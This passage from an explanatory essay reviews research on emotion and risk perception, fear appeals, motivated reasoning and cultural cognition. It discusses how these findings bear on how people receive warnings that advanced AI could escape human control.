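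The result for bad events matters most for warnings, and there the predicted contrast between fear and anger disappeared. Angrier people thought themselves more likely to suffer harms such as cancer or a car accident, and this remained true after the statistical adjustment. More fearful people also thought themselves more likely to suffer such harms. Anger was associated with optimism about good events, such as marrying someone wealthy, and about the events that Lerner and Keltner had classed as ambiguous, which included both good and bad ones.

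Fear was unrelated to the choice between the safe and risky responses to the pandemic. Angrier people were more willing to choose the risky response, but the correlation was only 0.10, slightly below the 0.12 that Lu and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues, which found that anger made people more willing to choose risky options but found no evidence that fear with an unrelated cause affected their choices. The theory also predicted that hope, which like fear supposedly involves uncertainty and little control, would make people more pessimistic about ambiguous events, but hopeful people were more optimistic.

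Chambers (2024), who handled the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*. The replication supports the general idea that two unpleasant emotions can have different effects, but it gives little support to the popular version, that anger makes dangers look smaller. It also did not repeat the fourth study, the only one in which the researchers changed people's emotions. Further experiments are therefore needed to test whether anger causes optimism.

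Neither team studied warnings. They measured how angry people usually were and asked them about their own lives, whereas someone hearing a warning may be angry at the company building the technology or at the person criticising it. Anger at the company could easily make its product seem more dangerous. Other unpleasant emotions, such as the disgust common in reactions to human enhancement, may have their own effects.

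### When frightening messages lead to action

Some warnings are fear appeals, which are messages meant to frighten people into doing something, such as giving up smoking. Many campaigners worry that frightening people will make them stop listening. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back Into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain when this happens.

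A message might warn that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes lung cancer. According to Witte, a listener first judges the threat by asking how serious lung cancer is and how likely her house is to contain radon. If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it seems serious and likely to affect her, she becomes afraid and considers the recommended action. She asks whether testing and ventilating the house would work, which Witte calls response efficacy, and whether she could manage it, which is self-efficacy.

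If she thinks she can protect herself, she tries to control the danger and orders a test. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny that radon is harmful, or decide that the message is manipulative. A more frightening message would then only make her more defensive.

Most people have no obvious way to protect themselves against an AI system beyond human control. Witte's model therefore predicts that a listener who finds the threat serious but sees nothing she can do about it may dismiss it as science fiction. She would be doing so to cope with her fear, not because she had found a flaw in the argument. Under the model, people can also dismiss the warning without being afraid, because they have considered the threat and found it unconvincing.

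*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 research articles, covering 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a less frightening one or none, and looked at effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The average effect was fairly small, at d = 0.29 in the direction the message recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

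Messages worked better when they told people that the recommended action would be effective and that they could carry it out, which agrees with Witte. But messages without this reassurance still had a positive effect on average, whereas her model predicts that people will reject a message that describes a severe threat without a remedy. Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in a University of Illinois press release, *There is something to fear* (2015), that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired.

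This is an average, so some individuals may still have become defensive. A stricter test gave Witte more support. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, included only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy of the recommended action and then measured behaviour. A more severe threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. But there were only six such experiments, and finding no effect at low efficacy does not show that the warnings backfired. The evidence that adding a workable remedy helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that leaving it out does harm.

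The evidence on fear appeals comes mainly from messages about health. The meta-analysis covers experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014 and does not test Witte's model on existential risk from AI. Experiments with messages about AI risk are more recent and far fewer. The subject could matter a great deal. A smoker who quits lowers her own risk of cancer, whatever other smokers do. Someone worried about AI can easily write to a legislator, so her self-efficacy is high, but she may reasonably doubt that the letter will change what the companies build. The experiments also measured success by whether people moved towards the recommendation, and a listener could do so while still believing that the speaker was exaggerating or hated the technology.

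## How people reason toward the conclusion they prefer

People who dislike a warning may argue themselves out of believing it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a preferred conclusion rather than an accurate one. Unlike the affect heuristic, in which people consult a feeling instead of the evidence, motivated reasoning can involve a lot of thought. Someone may read all the evidence and find fault with whatever contradicts the conclusion they prefer. That preference may come from a feeling about the technology, a financial interest or loyalty to a group.

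### How a preference affects reasoning

Psychologists argued for decades about whether motivated reasoning exists, because the experimental results could usually be explained another way. Suppose a student who has passed every earlier exam fails one and blames the exam. He may be protecting his pride, but given his record, a badly written exam may be the more likely explanation. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda tried to advance the debate by describing how a wish could change a belief.

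Kunda distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. She argued that people with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they succeed. But the goal influences which memories and rules of inference they use to build the case. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember her successes more readily than her failures, and work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

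Someone who hopes that embryo editing is safe may remember medical scares that came to nothing, while someone who hopes it will fail may remember drugs that harmed babies, and both may be remembering accurately.

A preference can also change how strictly people judge evidence. In one of her experiments, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. There was no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the danger as minor. The heavy coffee drinkers had the most to lose if the article was right, and they had no obvious advantage in judging medical research.

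Wanting to be accurate often helps people reason better. Kunda reviewed experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they took in the evidence. But in another experiment, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had read.

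### Experiments with mixed evidence

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people treat unwelcome evidence. The researchers recruited 48 undergraduates, some in favour of capital punishment and some against it, and showed each of them two invented studies, one that appeared to show that the death penalty deters murder and one that appeared to show that it does not. The studies used different methods, and the researchers swapped the results so that each method supported deterrence for some students and contradicted it for others.

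Students on both sides read the same mixed evidence, and each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing and better conducted. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence at face value and look for flaws in unwelcome evidence. Both groups also said that their views had become stronger, so by their own account they had moved further apart.

Later researchers confirmed the first finding more often than the second. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer examining arguments against their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation when people judged essays on two controversial issues. On capital punishment, people again reported that their attitudes had become more extreme.

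People's own reports of how their attitudes changed may be unreliable, because someone who has just spent half an hour criticising the other side may feel more certain without having changed position. It is better to measure attitudes before and after. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao concluded that people do move from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Some apparent polarization came from people who began with no opinion and then formed a moderate one.

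In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) thought earlier researchers had failed to find polarization because their materials were too dull and their measures too crude. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. They used arguments from real campaigners, such as the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after each task.

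In one task, Taber and Lodge asked students to rate the strength of four arguments for a policy and four against, and told them to set their feelings aside and be fair. The students still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly took 25–50% longer to read opposing arguments than ones they agreed with. In the second experiment, the researchers also asked students to write down their thoughts. The students wrote down more thoughts about opposing arguments, and nearly all of these were criticisms.

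In another task, students chose eight of 16 arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from. The most politically knowledgeable third chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time, even though the researchers had asked them to be even-handed so that they could explain the issue to others.

This time attitudes did become more extreme, but mainly among students who knew the most or felt the most strongly. After rating arguments on affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held positions about 27% further from neutral than before. Students who had rated the arguments one-sidedly also moved further from neutral, while those who had rated them evenly did not. But Taber and Lodge did not assign anyone to be knowledgeable or biased, so some other difference between the students could explain these results. They also counted some of the polarization results as significant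 at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

Taber and Lodge attribute the bias to the quick feelings that names and phrases evoke. If they are right, the affect heuristic and motivated reasoning can be stages of one process. A listener may react badly to a phrase such as "AI safety" and then use her knowledge of AI to find fault with what follows.

Liberals and conservatives both seem to judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. Ditto and colleagues (2018) combined experiments on this tendency in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* and found an average correlation of 0.245, with 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The average corresponds to about 6% of the variation in people's judgements, so the effect is consistent, but other influences, including the quality of the evidence, account for much of the variation.

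### Disliking the remedy

When warned of a problem, people may also doubt that it exists because they dislike the remedy it seems to call for. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell said, "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

In one of the four studies in *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) had Americans read the same scientific statement about how much the climate would warm, paired with one of two remedies. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the science when the remedy was government regulation, and 55% agreed when it was friendly to the free market.

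Liberals showed a similar pattern on crime. People who supported gun control judged violence by home intruders to be less serious when the proposed solution was to loosen gun laws than when it was to tighten them. Supporters of gun rights showed the opposite tendency, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A listener can infer a remedy that the speaker never proposed. An engineer might hear that advanced AI could escape human control and remember similar warnings that ended in calls for a pause, which would stop work she considers valuable. According to Campbell and Kay, her dislike of the pause may lead her to doubt the danger. In terms of the five beliefs a listener might take from a warning, she goes from "it carries a risk" to "somebody should stop it", rejects the second belief, and then rejects the first as well.

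People can also accept a warning too easily because they like the remedy it supports, which is the reverse of solution aversion. An illustrator who already wants to stop AI companies because they trained their models on her pictures may accept the same warning for this reason, but neither she nor the engineer has learned anything about whether AI could escape control.

If a ban would also give up large benefits, the engineer has good reason to require a high probability of harm before she supports it. She can do this and still accept the speaker's estimate of that probability. Solution aversion is the mistake of lowering the estimate because the ban would give up those benefits.

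The studies do not show that people make this mistake whenever a remedy bothers them. The experiments told participants the remedy, while the engineer has to guess it. One study closer to her situation found that people who expected climate policies to damage the economy were more sceptical about climate change, but this is a correlation, and sceptics may be readier to believe bad things about climate policies. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes the journalist Chris Mooney cautioning that presenting clean energy as a free-market solution might not make the climate issue less divisive in practice.

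Readers may also have treated the remedy as a clue to who wrote the text. A Republican who sees a climate forecast next to a proposal for more regulation may suspect that a political opponent chose the forecast. He would then be discounting a source he distrusts, which need not be motivated reasoning.

### Bias and honest distrust

A numerical example shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Suppose a listener gives a harm a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then hears a warning that is four times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, she should multiply her odds by four, which gives 4 to 4, or a 50% chance.

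If she dislikes the conclusion, she may treat the warning as only 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real as if it is not. Her odds then become 1.5 to 4, a chance of about 27%. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler describes motivated reasoners as acting as if they had received extra evidence for the belief they prefer. Here the imaginary evidence would be a reassurance about 2.67 times as likely if the harm is not real as if it is, which would reduce the warning's ratio from 4 to 1.5.

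Now take a listener who has no preference but doubts that the speaker knows much. She thinks that an informed speaker would give this warning with probability 0.8 if the harm is real and 0.2 if it is not. An uninformed speaker would give it with probability 0.5 either way, like someone tossing a coin. She gives one chance in three that this speaker is informed. The probability of hearing the warning is then

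(1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.6 if the harm is real, and

(1/3 × 0.2) + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if it is not.

The warning is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real as if it isn't, so she also ends up at 27%. Nobody could tell from their answers which listener was biased and which was merely distrustful.

Asking listeners what they think of the speaker does not settle the question either. The table compares the distrustful listener with another who also updates by Bayes' rule and is just as unsure about the speaker, but who starts by giving the harm an 80% chance.

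| | Doubtful listener | Worried listener |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm before the warning | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of harm after it | 27% | 86% |
| Chance that the speaker is informed, before | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that the speaker is informed, after | 24% | 40% |

When a speaker warns of a harm, listeners who doubt the harm think less of the speaker, while those who already worry about it think more of the speaker. Informed speakers seldom warn of harms that are not real, so to a listener who thinks the harm is probably not real, the warning suggests that the speaker is guessing. People reason the same way when they blame the scales for showing that a bag of sugar weighs 40 kilograms. Students who judged a study of the death penalty to be badly conducted because they disagreed with its result may have been reasoning this way.

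In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* (working paper 2018, journal version 2019), Druckman and McGrath show that researchers have trouble identifying motivated reasoning about climate change. Many researchers explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans by saying that people reject information that contradicts their existing views. Druckman and McGrath reply that the evidence fits equally well with the idea that people want to be accurate but disagree about which sources to trust. They do not show that motivated reasoning about the climate is rare.

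Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, explain why two common kinds of experiment have difficulty isolating the effect of what people want to believe. In one, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a congenial or an uncongenial result, as Lord, Ross and Lepper did. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an opposing party. Both are meant to change what people want to believe, but they also change other things. A different result may fit better or worse with what people already know, and a different source may have a different record of being right. Random assignment does not solve this, because it assigns people to all of these changes at once.

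Taber and Lodge had accepted part of this objection in their paper. They wrote that a reader could replace "bias" with "skepticism" throughout, since new political information often comes from opponents who want to mislead. But they also pointed out that people who interpret all new evidence as support for what they already think can never learn that they are wrong.

Psychologists who believe the bias is real have tried to answer with better experiments. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto ran four studies with 4,010 participants, comparing people who judged politically relevant science in the usual way with people who judged it without seeing the results. Blinding reduced the bias, according to the title of Celniker's (2022) dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*. But blinding alone does not separate preference from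 distrust, because people who cannot see a surprising result also cannot reason that the method must be faulty. To tell the two apart, researchers also have to account for what people believed beforehand.

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), Thaler asked people questions on topics such as crime and climate change, and had them give an estimate that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was above or below their estimate, and had to judge whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Because they considered "above" and "below" equally likely, the message gave them no information about the source. Someone following Bayes' rule would therefore trust both messages equally, however strong their earlier opinions.

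People put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on topics including immigration, racial discrimination and gun laws. So distrust can itself be motivated by what the listener wants to believe. In the numerical example, a listener might put the chance that the speaker is informed at one in three only because she dislikes his message, and would put it at two in three if he said the opposite.

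In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler used the same method on topics such as cancer survival, where nearly everyone hopes for the same answer. He found no tendency to trust good news more. This suggests that people do not dismiss a warning merely because they would be happier if it were false. They seem to need some further stake in the answer, such as a political one.

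The drawback of Thaler's method is that real warnings never come from a source that is either always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, designed a test that works with ordinary political information. It relies on Bayes' rule, under which the order in which people learn things should not affect their final beliefs. But a motivated reasoner who learns early which answer she wants may interpret everything afterwards to suit it.

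In the first experiment, Americans read reasons for and against real ballot propositions and learned, either before or after reading them, which party's supporters tended to back each proposition. Participants followed their own party's endorsement, which had more than twice the influence of a reason in favour, and they found reasons on their party's side more persuasive. The endorsement had no more influence when it came first, although both results look like bias and it should have had more if people were using it to decide which reasons to dismiss.

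In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, supporting the proposition in the argument made them about 7% likelier to favour it in their intended vote than opposing it did. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%, which suggests that having a position to defend changed how they read the information.

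Little and Nunnari conclude that motivated reasoning is less common in politics than many people think, and that arguing may bring it out more than party loyalty does. The propositions had supporters and opponents in both parties, though, so party loyalty might have a larger effect on questions that already divide the parties. If the conclusion about arguing holds more widely, someone who reads a warning about AI while preparing to rebut or defend it on a panel is at more risk of bias than someone who reads it out of curiosity.

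Researchers disagree about whether thinking harder makes the bias worse. Taber and Lodge found the most bias among people who knew the most about politics. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's updated political beliefs with what Bayes' rule required, and found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer. Both findings could be right, because political knowledge and analytic thinking are different things. An expert's knowledge gives her more ways to find fault with a warning, and also makes her better able to notice when the faults are real.

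### Do people move the wrong way?

Honest distrust can weaken the effect of a warning, but it should rarely reverse it. In the table, both listeners became more worried after the warning, even though one of them lost confidence in the speaker. A listener who thinks a speaker is completely uninformed should ignore him. For a warning to make her less worried, she would have to think he was more likely to give it when there was no danger. She might think this if, for instance, she believed he was trying to distract attention from something else, but that belief is unusual. If people often moved away from the evidence, distrust would not easily explain it.

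Early experiments on political beliefs suggested that correcting a false claim sometimes makes people believe it more strongly. Researchers called this the backfire effect, and it became a popular explanation for why arguing with opponents is useless.

Larger experiments have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose politically divisive subjects, where a backfire was most likely, and found no correction that reliably caused one. In three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, Guess and Coppock (2020) found no evidence that opposing information strengthened people's views.

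Defenders of the theory of motivated reasoning can object that these experiments were too mild. A political scientist who has worked with Porter and Wood considers this objection in *The Fairest Test*. The writer was surprised that beliefs had kept moving towards the evidence, even among sceptics. But Taber and Lodge might say that the beliefs were not worth defending, that the information was not emotional enough and that the issues were too remote from people's lives. The experiments on corrections also dealt largely with claims that somebody could check. A warning about what advanced AI might do in 20 years is a forecast that nobody can check yet, so a listener who wants to reject it can do so far more easily.

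Backfire is rare, but people may still update less than they should. The biased listener who went from 20% to 27% moved in the right direction, but by less than a quarter of the distance to 50%. In an experiment she would count as persuaded by the evidence. A speaker who warns a sceptical audience can therefore expect to move it slightly towards the warning more often than away from it. The speaker cannot tell from the size of the movement whether the audience was biased or doubted the speaker.

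## How group identity affects which risks people believe in

Michael Thaler's experiments suggested that people distort evidence only when they have some stake in the answer. In disputes about large public dangers, the stake may be their standing with friends, colleagues and neighbours. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues use the term identity-protective cognition for motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group.

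### The price of disagreeing

A rancher might live in a county where nearly everyone thinks that scientists exaggerate climate change. Being wrong about the issue would have almost no effect on the climate, because he has one vote among millions and produces a tiny share of the world's emissions. But if he tells his neighbours that he is worried, he may lose friends and customers within weeks.

An accurate but unpopular belief benefits a person only if the expected value of its effect on government policy is greater than what they lose socially by disagreeing with their neighbours. If the belief has a one in ten million chance of changing policy, and the better policy would be worth $100,000 to them, that expected value is one cent, which is less than almost any friendship is worth.

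In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan describes people as unconsciously adopting their group's beliefs about risk. He argues that a belief at odds with one's group can damage relations with other members, interfere with practices the group values, or make the group look foolish, which lowers the self-esteem people get from belonging to it. In *Fixing the Communications Failures* (2010), he writes that this gives people a strong emotional predisposition to reject such beliefs.

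The argument has gaps. The rancher could believe the scientists and keep quiet without losing anything. Sharing a belief may be easier than faking it for years, but some people who deny a risk in a survey may only be repeating what their group says. The rancher may also care about everyone else the policy would affect, which would make V enormous. And q is much larger for a senator, or for an engineer who decides whether to release an AI system.

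The argument should also apply less to private dangers. A homeowner who wrongly dismisses a radon warning will breathe the radon herself, whatever her neighbours think.

### Two scales for measuring values

To test whether people's groups shape their beliefs about risk, Kahan and his colleagues group people by their values. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values on hierarchy, equality and individual freedom. It grew out of the work of the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that disputes about danger are partly disputes about what society should be like. Calling an activity dangerous usually means blaming the people who engage in it, so people notice the dangers that discredit ways of life they dislike.

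Kahan's team measures values on two scales:

- Hierarchy–egalitarianism concerns whether wealth, authority and duties should depend on characteristics such as sex, race and class. Agreeing that the country has gone too far in pushing equal rights moves a person towards the hierarchical end, and agreeing that wealth should be more equal moves her towards the egalitarian end.
- Individualism–communitarianism concerns whether people should look after themselves or society should look after its members. Agreeing that the government interferes too much in everyday life counts as individualist, and agreeing that society must meet everyone's basic needs counts as communitarian.

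Participants say how strongly they agree or disagree with each statement. The researchers reverse the scores for statements that favour the opposite end of the scale, then add up all the scores. The full scales have about 30 statements in all, and the short ones have six each. Researchers check such scales with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with others that point the same way. For the short scales, alpha was 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism, both respectable values.

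Earlier researchers used a separate scale for each outlook, so someone could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism. The theory could not predict which risks that person would believe in. A single scale with hierarchy at one end and egalitarianism at the other gives each person one position.

The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will doubt that industry and technology are dangerous. Individualists dislike the regulation that such dangers would justify, and hierarchical people take warnings about them as accusations against the authorities. Egalitarian communitarians, who tend to see commerce as a source of inequality and selfishness, should believe in the same dangers more readily.

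In *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007) used cultural values to explain why white men in the United States rate many risks lower than women and minorities do. In a national sample of 1,800 people, hierarchical white men were extremely sceptical of environmental risks. Once the researchers took values and this group's scepticism into account, the differences by race and sex disappeared. Kahan argues that these men have the most status to lose, because much of it comes from positions in industry and government. The survey results fit this explanation but do not test it directly, because the researchers did not measure what status the men expected to lose.

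### The nanotechnology experiment

Most people have heard for years what their side thinks about climate change or guns before researchers ask them. Kahan, Braman, Slovic, Gastil and Cohen wanted to see opinions form, so they chose nanotechnology, which few people knew about. They published their experiment in 2009 as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*.

Nanotechnology involves making materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, where substances can behave in unfamiliar ways. In December 2006, about 1,850 American adults answered questions about it online. Around 1,500 read only a neutral description. The other 350 also read one paragraph on possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one on possible risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then said whether the benefits would outweigh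 the risks.

In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues report the views of participants who were not given the extra paragraphs. Of these participants, 81% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 89% gave an opinion. A majority (53%) expected more benefit than risk, while 36% expected the opposite. The best predictor of their answers was whether nanotechnology made them feel good or bad, as the affect heuristic would suggest. Republicans' and Democrats' answers were the same on average.

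The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Values | Description only | Description and both paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |

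Across the whole sample, the paragraphs barely changed the average, which was 2.66 without them and 2.65 with them. But the groups moved in different directions. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists without the paragraphs, but less favourable with them. The order of liberals and conservatives also reversed. Republicans and Democrats moved further apart, but not by a statistically significant amount.

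Individualism seems to have mattered more than hierarchy. Hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians shifted equally towards seeing a risk, although the theory expects hierarchical people to play risks down.

The result also bears on scientists' common hope that the public will accept a technology once it understands it. Among people who had read only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology expected more benefit than risk, compared with 47% of the rest. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, argue that familiarity did not cause this optimism. The familiar group also worried less about guns, nuclear power and mad cow disease, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those fears. People with individualistic values were more likely to have learned about nanotechnology. The average opinion of people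 who knew little about it hardly changed when the researchers gave them information.

Kahan's later account of the experiment gives percentages that make the effect look larger than the raw averages do. Without the paragraphs, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 61% of egalitarian communitarians expected more benefit than risk. With them, 86% of the individualists and 23% of the communitarians did. These percentages are predictions from a statistical model that holds other characteristics constant. In the raw averages, the two groups moved apart by 0.32 points on a scale three points long. The tests of these differences were one-tailed, and only about 350 people read the paragraphs, an average of fewer than 90 for each combination of values.

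The wording of the question creates another difficulty, because whether benefits outweigh risks depends partly on what a person cares about. Two readers could agree on how likely nanotechnology is to produce cheap energy and spying devices and still disagree on whether the energy is worth the spying. Kahan describes such conflicts as being over facts rather than values, but answers to this question don't distinguish the two.

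The experiment suggests that groups can start with the same opinion of an unfamiliar technology and divide after reading the same balanced text, without any politician telling them what to think. An early poll showing no division is therefore weak evidence that a technology will stay out of politics, and so is a poll showing enthusiasm among the few people who know about it.

### Does knowing more help?

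*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examined how Americans' knowledge of science and skill with numbers related to how serious a risk they thought climate change was. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, the people who scored highest were not the most worried, and the divide between people with different cultural values was greatest among them. This suggests that people don't disagree about the danger simply because some of them don't understand the science, since those who understand it best would then agree most.

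Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict between each person's interest in sharing the beliefs of those close to her and everyone's interest in the public using the best science. A person who reasons well may be better at defending what her group believes. In the Science News article *Climate skepticism not rooted in science illiteracy*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia said that some of the most scientifically literate critics listen to experts only to prepare counterarguments.

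However, the survey only measured what people already knew. People who follow science closely may also follow politics closely, and so know better what their side thinks. They may also have read more, from sources they already trusted. Either could widen the divide even if reasoning ability had no effect.

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tried to isolate reasoning ability in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table described a trial of a skin cream:

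| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in 75% of the people who used the cream and 84% of those who did not, so the cream appears to do harm. Many people conclude that it works because they notice that 223 is the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Still others were told that the numbers described crime in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

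People who were better with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the handgun ban problem, numerical skill helped much more when the correct answer suited a person's politics, so liberals and conservatives who were good with numbers disagreed the most. Kahan's team concluded that people use their skill selectively, accepting an apparent result if they like it and checking the numbers more carefully if they don't.

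A later study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), did not support the claim about skill. The original experiment also could not separate the effect of people's preferences from that of their prior beliefs, a problem that Tappin, Pennycook and Rand identified in similar experiments. It is therefore unsafe to assume that clever people are especially prone to bias, although there is little sign that being clever keeps them from disagreeing along group lines.

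### Cues from leaders and experts

The people in the nanotechnology experiment had to work out for themselves which opinion suited their values. Usually a party leader or commentator tells people this. Leaders and their supporters mostly agree to begin with, so it is hard to see who is following whom.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a way around this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so the researchers could truthfully tell some Americans that he supported the liberal policy and others that he supported the conservative one. They compared both groups with people who heard nothing about his position. Many Republicans moved towards whichever policy they heard he supported. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were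 the most likely to follow him.

The experiment is good evidence that loyalty can outweigh political principle, because a Republican president's support does not make a liberal policy conservative. It does not show that people distorted evidence. Someone with no time to study a policy may sensibly adopt the opinion of a politician she trusts, and the least informed people were among those who did this most. The experiment also measured support for policies rather than beliefs about danger.

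Kahan describes a study in which he, Jenkins-Smith and Braman asked people whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Each author had a doctorate from one elite university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Only the book excerpt varied, presenting the risk as either high or low. People were far more likely to call the author an expert when the excerpt matched the view common among people who shared their values.

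In a separate survey, people on each side believed that most scientists agreed with them, and both sides were wrong about the National Academy's position whenever it differed from their own. So people who reject a scientific consensus may not realize they are rejecting it. They may have mainly noticed and remembered the experts who agreed with them.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that values explain only a small share of the differences between people, and the nanotechnology data are an example. Kahan and colleagues used 15 characteristics, including sex, education, politics and the two value scales, to predict opinions among people who read only the description. Together these explained 18% of the variation, but the two scales added less than 0.2% to what the others explained. Feelings about nanotechnology added 11% when the researchers included them.

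Defenders can reply that, under the theory, values matter only once people have learned enough to see which side a technology belongs to, and that these people had learned almost nothing. Kahan reports that on guns, abortion and the environment, values predicted beliefs about risk better than education, income, personality or political ideology did. Even the best predictor may leave most of the variation unexplained, but a small average effect can still matter in politics, where a few percentage points can decide elections.

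A related objection is that the scales just measure political opinions. Someone who agrees that government regulations are a waste of time will probably oppose regulating factories, and it would not be surprising if he also thought pollution was exaggerated. The nanotechnology experiment answers this objection better than surveys about pollution do, because the paragraphs did not mention regulation.

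Critics also argue that researchers mistake prior beliefs for group loyalty, since an egalitarian may distrust companies because of their past conduct, whatever her friends think. Kahan replies that most participants in the nanotechnology experiment had no earlier opinion of nanotechnology. But participants who were more worried about nuclear power and global warming also felt worse about nanotechnology. They may have applied a general lesson from other technologies, which is often sensible.

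Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers invented four experts and gave them photographs and book titles that made their values obvious. One had written against sexism and corporate profit, and another against immigration and big government. Of the approximately 1,500 Americans who took part, some read unattributed arguments for and against the vaccine, while others read the same arguments under the names of two of these experts.

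Among people who saw no arguments, hierarchical individualists were less likely than egalitarian communitarians to think the vaccine was safe. Anonymous arguments widened the gap, and it widened further when each argument came from the kind of expert people would expect to make it. When each expert made the opposite argument instead, the gap shrank, and individualists and communitarians even swapped positions.

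The arguments were identical, so prior beliefs about vaccines cannot explain why switching the experts changed people's opinions, but trust could. Kahan himself proposes that people use shared values as a sign of knowledge and honesty. The experiment therefore shows that group identity affects beliefs about risk, but not that people were protecting their standing in the group. The HPV vaccine also fits poorly with the argument about the social consequences of disagreeing, because a parent who is wrong about the vaccine may harm her own daughter.

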